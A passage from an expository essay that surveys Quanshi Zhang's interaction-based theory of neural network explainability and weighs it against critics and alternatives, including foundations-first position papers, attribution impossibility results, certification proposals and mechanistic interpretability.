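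The division of the input matters because the score for a phrase need not equal the sum of the scores for its words. Zheng and colleagues trace this conflict to interactions that involve some of the words in the phrase but not all of them. They define the attribution of a group S as

φ(S) = Σ (|S| / |T|) I(T),

where the sum runs over every set T that contains the whole of S, and I(T) includes both AND and OR effects. An interaction among five tokens, for example, gives two fifths of its effect to a group of two of them.

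This definition gives the phrase "not good" a score of −3.0, while the Shapley values of the two words add up to −1.5. The difference is the 1.5 that the words contribute separately. Zheng and colleagues argue that researchers should accept such conflicts as unavoidable and explain them. But a reader could easily misunderstand the score of −3.0, because masking the whole phrase changes the output by only 1.5.

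Zhang and his co-authors also propose three metrics for judging whether a network treats a group as a unit. One of them, Q, is the share of the group's total interaction strength that comes from interactions containing all of its members. In a film review, the phrase "mesmerizing performances" had a Q of 0.743 in BERT-large, a language model, while "rivaling blair", which cuts the name "blair witch" in half, had a Q of 0.425. Researchers can therefore check a proposed grouping against the network's behaviour instead of relying only on intuition. They must still choose the smallest units, and Zhang and his co-authors accept that no division of the input has universal support.

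A strict definition of an interaction also does not establish what the interaction means. In *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?*, Li and Zhang (2023) wrote that there was no solid guarantee that interactions represent meaningful concepts. In experiments, they found interactions that were sparse, shared between inputs and useful for telling categories apart, which they described as "partially aligned with human intuition". Some remain puzzling. For example, in one network that recognized motorbikes, the combination of the front wheel, the middle of the frame and the back of the frame usually counted against the label "motorbike".

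Zhang and colleagues concede in the 2026 paper that AND and OR interactions are not the only possible representation of what a network does. They describe their method as projecting the network's patterns onto the space of interactions, and say that the result is not fully equivalent to the function the network computes. In the sky example, a pattern that takes one OR interaction to describe takes 1,023 AND interactions, so how simple a network looks depends partly on which kinds of interaction the researchers choose to describe it with.

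### Correcting a model through its interactions

Zhang proposes using all this for communicative learning, in which people inspect a network's interactions and adjust the wrong ones. He had already listed "communicative learning at the semantic level" as a research topic in the IJCAI slides. His former supervisor Song-Chun Zhu uses the term more broadly. *Communicative Learning* (Yuan and Zhu, 2023) treats learning in general as a process of communication, modelled on how people cooperate and teach.

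In ordinary training, engineers who find a mistake usually add examples and hope that the network learns the right thing from them. With communicative learning, a doctor might see that a surgery model relies on an interaction between a tumour and a label printed on the scan, and ask for only that interaction to be removed. Zhang and colleagues present communicative learning as a complement to ordinary training.

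The 2026 paper describes correcting a network this way as a potential application and reports no experiment testing it. Such a correction would also be harder than editing a list of rules. Zhang and colleagues stress that the whole network, rather than particular neurons, encodes each interaction. The engineers would therefore have no single component to change. They would need to retrain the network to weaken the faulty interaction, then check that the others remained.

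## How other researchers have responded

Few researchers have criticized Zhang by name in print. Students and engineers have taken up his theory of interactions, while most researchers who share or reject his view of explainable AI argue their case without discussing him. Ren and colleagues' proof of sparsity passed peer review at the 2024 International Conference on Learning Representations, but reviewers can accept a proof without agreeing that the whole field should rest on axioms.

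### Uptake in China and beyond

Duan (2024), a doctoral student at Beijing Institute of Technology, adopted nearly all of Zhang's argument in a seminar talk, *DNN中的理论可解释性* ("Theoretical interpretability in deep neural networks"). Duan said the fundamental goal was to find first principles that are "provable, measurable, verifiable", and repeated both Zhang's division between semantic and mathematical explanation and Zhang's complaint that semantic methods cannot corroborate one another. But Duan limited the demand for rigour, arguing that it hardly matters whether anyone can explain the model in the most basic applications, while finance, medicine and the military need reliability.

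All seven works in Duan's reference list come from Zhang's group, so the seminar is evidence that the argument has spread but doesn't test it independently. Duan did question whether one of the group's early methods, which considered only groups of consecutive words, would lose links to the wider context. Duan also listed remaining work, including finding the best way to mask an input and proving that the same interactions recur in different models.

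Huiqi Deng, an assistant professor at Xi'an Jiaotong University, presented the theory to an AI safety audience in *Unified Explanation of DNN Inference Logic & Representation*, a talk for the research organization FAR.AI. She is Zhang's co-author on the fourteen-method paper and on the study of sparse concepts by Ren and colleagues, and she described the theory as the work of "our group". Deng said that popular methods can produce the same heatmap for "cat" and "dog", and she used the words "never", "fails" and "impress" to show how interactions can capture a double negative. She also said that adversarial attacks mainly disrupt complex interactions. She concluded that interactions can help people debug networks, but gave no example of a network debugged this way.

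In April 2026, a laboratory at Seoul National University discussed the sparsity paper by Ren and colleagues.

In 2025, engineers applied interactions to a network that recognizes which of eleven methods a radio transmitter used to encode its data. They echoed Zhang's complaint that everyday engineering explanations lack mathematical rigour. But they divided each signal's time–frequency image into 225 cells, so an exact calculation would need 2²²⁵ masked inputs. Zhang's group checks every masked version when it uses ten parts, but nobody can do that with 225, so the engineers estimated the interactions from samples.

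Outside Zhang's group, the most relevant evidence on sparsity comes from SPEX, a 2025 method for explaining language models. It searches for important interactions in inputs of about 1,000 parts by assuming that only a few interactions matter. Its developers reported that it reproduced the models' outputs up to 20% better than methods that score each part separately. This supports the general idea of sparsity, and does so for much longer inputs than Zhang has tested.

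SPEX uses a Fourier transform, which builds the output from odd-or-even patterns instead of ANDs and ORs, so it does not confirm Zhang's version of sparsity. A two-part AND takes four Fourier terms, so a model that relies on a few small groups will look simple either way. But a ten-part AND takes 1,024. Conversely, the odd-or-even task that produces many AND interactions takes just one Fourier term and a constant.

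Huang Haiping, a physicist at Sun Yat-sen University, wants a different kind of theory, based on statistical mechanics, the branch of physics that derives the behaviour of a whole system, such as the pressure of a gas, from its many small components. He does not discuss Zhang in his 2023 perspective, but the eight challenges he sets out for a theory of intelligence include generalization and vulnerability to adversarial attacks, which Zhang also wants to explain.

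Huang's model is the Hopfield network, a simplified network that physicists used to explain how a memory can be recovered from a fragment. It is biologically unrealistic, but Huang argues that a theory should leave out most details and keep the few quantities that strongly affect the system's behaviour. Zhang objects to theorems that depend on simplified networks, whereas Huang thinks a theory begins with that kind of simplification. Huang is also more cautious than Zhang, and writes that he is unsure whether neural networks have universal principles with a concise mathematical form.

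### A separate call for foundations

The closest parallel to Zhang's criticism is the 2026 ICML position paper by Moshkovitz and colleagues, which argues that explainability research must put foundations before ad hoc methods. It does not cite Zhang. One of its authors, Cynthia Rudin, spoke at his 2021 workshop, but its argument is independent and should not be counted as support for his theory.

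Moshkovitz and colleagues had a language model answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each of 617 papers from three leading machine learning conferences. About 77% of the papers proposed a new method, but only 11% formally defined what an explanation should achieve. Roughly 20% emphasized theory, but usually on side issues. The percentages are approximate because the model agreed with the researchers on only 88% of the 25 answers they checked by hand.

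They also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners. Only 29% had chosen a method because rigorous research supported it, while 53% cited ease of use or good documentation. Of those surveyed, 44% did not know how to check the quality of an explanation. Even so, about three quarters said explanations had helped them at least moderately. This suggests a method can be useful without a proof. However, satisfied users may have been more likely to respond, and earlier research found that some practitioners like explanations they misunderstand.

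By "foundations", the paper means four things:

- **Definitions:** what the researchers want to explain, to whom and for what purpose.
- **Properties:** what a good explanation must satisfy, such as faithfulness, with a test for each property.
- **Evaluations:** whether the explanation helps people do a particular task better.
- **Applications:** what someone can do with the explanation, and who has the authority to do it.

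Moshkovitz and colleagues have a broader idea of a foundation than Zhang does. They say that a definition need not be purely mathematical, and that foundations are not limited to theorems about existing methods. One of their favourite examples is the counterfactual explanation, which identifies the smallest change to an input that would change the output. A rejected loan applicant might learn that the model would have approved the loan if their income had been £2,000 higher. That statement is precise, anyone with access to the model can test it, and the applicant may be able to act on it.

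Zhang's theory meets some of these standards better than others. It defines an interaction exactly, and experiments could have shown that interactions were not sparse. But universal matching could not have failed, because it holds for any function. The 2026 paper by Zhang and colleagues also reports no study of whether people understand interactions or make better decisions with them. Moshkovitz and colleagues list "axiomatic claims with no evidence" as a common pitfall, although they do not mention interactions. They mainly criticize methods that promise to help people, and largely exempt research that seeks a scientific understanding of networks. Zhang could claim that exemption for his theory, but not for his proposal that doctors use it to correct a surgery model.

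Moshkovitz and colleagues respond to the objection that explainable AI might succeed without a theory, as deep learning did. They argue that deep learning researchers could see their progress because predictions kept improving on shared benchmarks. Explainable AI has no comparable measure of progress, they argue, so a steady supply of new methods is more likely to add to the confusion.

*Explainability Research Must Focus on Foundations rather than Ad hoc Methods* (Srinivas, 2026) is a personal account of the project. Srinivas traces the project to a 2023 workshop on practical applications that attracted surprisingly few papers on the subject. He admits that the team's own papers do not necessarily meet its standards. He hopes the field will eventually agree on a challenge like ImageNet, the image classification benchmark that let computer vision researchers measure their progress.

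Researchers who agree that the field lacks foundations disagree about what those foundations should be. *Explainable AI is Causality in Disguise* (Karimi, 2026) proposes causality. *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* (Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg, 2025) compares explanations to statistics such as averages, which summarize something complicated and are useful only if people know what question they answer. *From Interpretability Methods to Interpretable Models* (Colin, Oliver and Serre, 2026) proposes spending less effort on new methods and more on measuring how interpretable models are and whether they are improving. This is close to Zhang's demand for metrics, but it starts from existing tools instead of a new theory.

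### Can axioms make an explanation correct or useful?

In 2024, Blair Bilodeau and three co-authors published an impossibility result for some of the best-founded attribution methods, those that satisfy linearity and efficiency, including SHAP and integrated gradients. They proved that for reasonably flexible models, such as neural networks, these methods can do no better than random guessing at predicting how a model will behave when an input changes.

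A model with one input illustrates the problem. Suppose the baseline is 0, the actual input is 1, and there are two candidate models:

f(x) = x  and  g(x) = 3x − 2x².

The models f and g both output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the actual input, so any method that satisfies efficiency must give the input a score of 1 in both. If the input rises slightly to 1.1, f's output rises to 1.1 but g's falls to 0.88. Someone who sees only the score cannot tell whether raising the input will raise or lower the output.

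This example also applies to interactions. They too compare the actual input with its masked version, so the input has an effect of 1 in both models. The score correctly measures how the output differs from the baseline, but many people who see it will want to know what happens if they change the input a little. Bilodeau and his co-authors recommend deciding on the question first and then, where possible, answering it by running the model on changed inputs.

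Zhang could fairly reply that a heuristic heatmap has the same weakness and lacks even a definition of what it measures. Because the Shapley value has an exact definition, researchers could prove what it fails to reveal. This is a good argument for strict definitions, but it does not show that following from axioms makes a measure useful.

Even a correct explanation can leave out what its user needs. Moshkovitz and colleagues describe a heatmap that correctly highlights a breast lesion in a mammogram. A radiologist who has already found the lesion learns nothing from the heatmap about risk factors, the diagnosis or what to do next.

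Nick Oh (2026) makes a related point in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations*. Even if a model predicts a phenomenon reliably and an explanation describes the model faithfully, this does not establish that the phenomenon works the way the model does. For example, a network might predict a disease accurately from an interaction between a patient's age and postcode. A perfect account of that interaction would not show that postcodes cause the disease, although it might suggest something for doctors to investigate.

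### Testing performance instead

In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) want certification by qualified experts to replace attempts to explain black boxes to users after the fact. The experts would check AI systems' predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes. The paper distinguishes trust, a feeling of confidence, from reliance, which can rest on a record of good performance even if nobody understands the mechanism.

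This approach would suit the owner of Zhang's self-driving car, who could learn more about the risk of an accident from a long record of driving in varied conditions than from any current list of interactions.

Afroogh and colleagues also argue that explaining a black box is paradoxical. If a simpler model used as an explanation were completely faithful to the original model, the original would no longer be a black box and would need no explanation. If the original is still a black box, the explanation must be either unfaithful or not known to be faithful.

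This argument leaves out a possibility suggested by Zhang's experiments, that a short list of interactions can be measurably faithful on the masked versions of one input while the network remains a black box on other inputs.

Certification can also miss faults. If a surgery model relies on labels that one hospital prints on its scans, it may pass every test there and fail at a hospital that prints none. More varied tests might reveal the fault, but only if the testers thought to include unlabelled scans. An explanation of the model could help them see what to test. Afroogh and colleagues' position allows for this, since they support technical analysis of a model as long as nobody presents it as an explanation of the real world.

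Interpretability researchers at Google DeepMind took a pragmatic approach in late 2025, judging interpretability by its results on real tasks. Earlier that year, they had reported negative results on practical tasks for sparse autoencoders and made them a lower priority. A sparse autoencoder is a network that re-expresses another network's internal activity as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time.

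The best argument for this approach is that results can show when a method only looks convincing. Researchers could plant a fault in the surgery model, give one group of engineers its interactions and another group only a list of its mistakes, and see which group finds the fault sooner. If the interactions gave no advantage, their axioms would be of little use to the engineers. If they did help, the result might still not apply to other faults, and a theory could help researchers work out when it would.

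### The disagreement with mechanistic interpretability

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a network through its internal parts, such as neurons, features and circuits. In the 2026 paper, Zhang and colleagues contrast this with their own approach, saying that interactions transfer between inputs and between models, "whereas individual neurons do not exhibit similar transferability". They suggest that interactions may therefore be more fundamental.

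To test transfer between language models, the researchers compared Qwen2.5-7B with a DeepSeek model based on Llama, and Phi-4 with a DeepSeek model based on Qwen. They gave both models in each pair the same text and counted an interaction as shared if it was salient in both and had the same sign. The paired models shared a large proportion of their interaction effects, especially those of single words and pairs of words. The researchers drew no strong conclusions about interactions among eight to ten words, which were extremely rare.

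This is real evidence of transfer, but it comes from a favourable test. The researchers explained only next words that both models ranked as most likely, so they compared the models where their predictions already matched. It is also not very surprising that the same word supports the same prediction in two competent models. The result would be more impressive if it held for larger groups of words, or for texts on which the models' predictions differ.

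The paper describes no experiment that tests its claim about neurons. A fair test would match neurons in the same pairs of models by how they respond to many texts, then measure how many have a counterpart. Interactions are also easier to compare because they are defined over parts of the input, which are identical for both models, whereas the neurons of two networks have no common labels. Shapley values are easy to compare for the same reason, so ease of comparison does not make a measure fundamental.

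Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, say that the variables that matter in a network are generally features rather than individual neurons. Researchers must infer these features, much as physicists inferred the existence of subatomic particles. Even if Zhang is right about neurons, the features might still transfer.

The deeper disagreement is about faithfulness. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it produces the same outputs as the model. To be explanatorily faithful, it must also give values for each layer that are close to the model's activations at that layer.

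Suppose two programs compute the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to n. One adds them one at a time, and the other calculates n(n + 1)/2. They always give the same answer, but "it multiplies two numbers and halves the result" describes only the second.

Interactions cannot distinguish between two networks that give the same outputs on every masked version of an input, even if the networks work differently inside. By Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition, interactions can be behaviourally faithful on those inputs, but they offer no intermediate steps to check. Yet the axiom of implementation invariance requires explanations not to depend on a network's inner workings. Its supporters consider this necessary for rigour, while critics see it as a failure to describe the mechanism.

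Which standard is better depends on the purpose. A doctor can tell from the network's behaviour alone whether a printed label affected a recommendation, but an engineer who wants to remove the label's influence without retraining the network needs to know where to intervene. Mechanistic interpretability is meant to provide that knowledge but does not yet do so reliably. Moshkovitz and colleagues cite studies in which sparse autoencoders were worse than simpler methods at steering a model's behaviour, and complain that researchers have not properly defined the "concepts" these tools are supposed to find.

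Ayonrinde and Jaburi also disagree with Zhang about what would make the field a science. They argue that interpretability is a natural science, in which researchers make conjectures and try to refute them by experiment. In their view it "is not a formal science", one that proves theorems from axioms, even though networks are mathematical objects. Zhang's own work fits the description of a natural science better than his rhetoric suggests, because the main evidence that interactions are sparse comes from experiments.

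Mechanistic interpretability also lacks a proved foundation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that its success depends on a conjecture, which they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, that people can understand the algorithms learned by networks that generalize. Zhang's approach relies on a similar hope, that a short list of interactions will be meaningful to people. He has measured how short the list is, but his experiments have only begun to address whether people can understand it.
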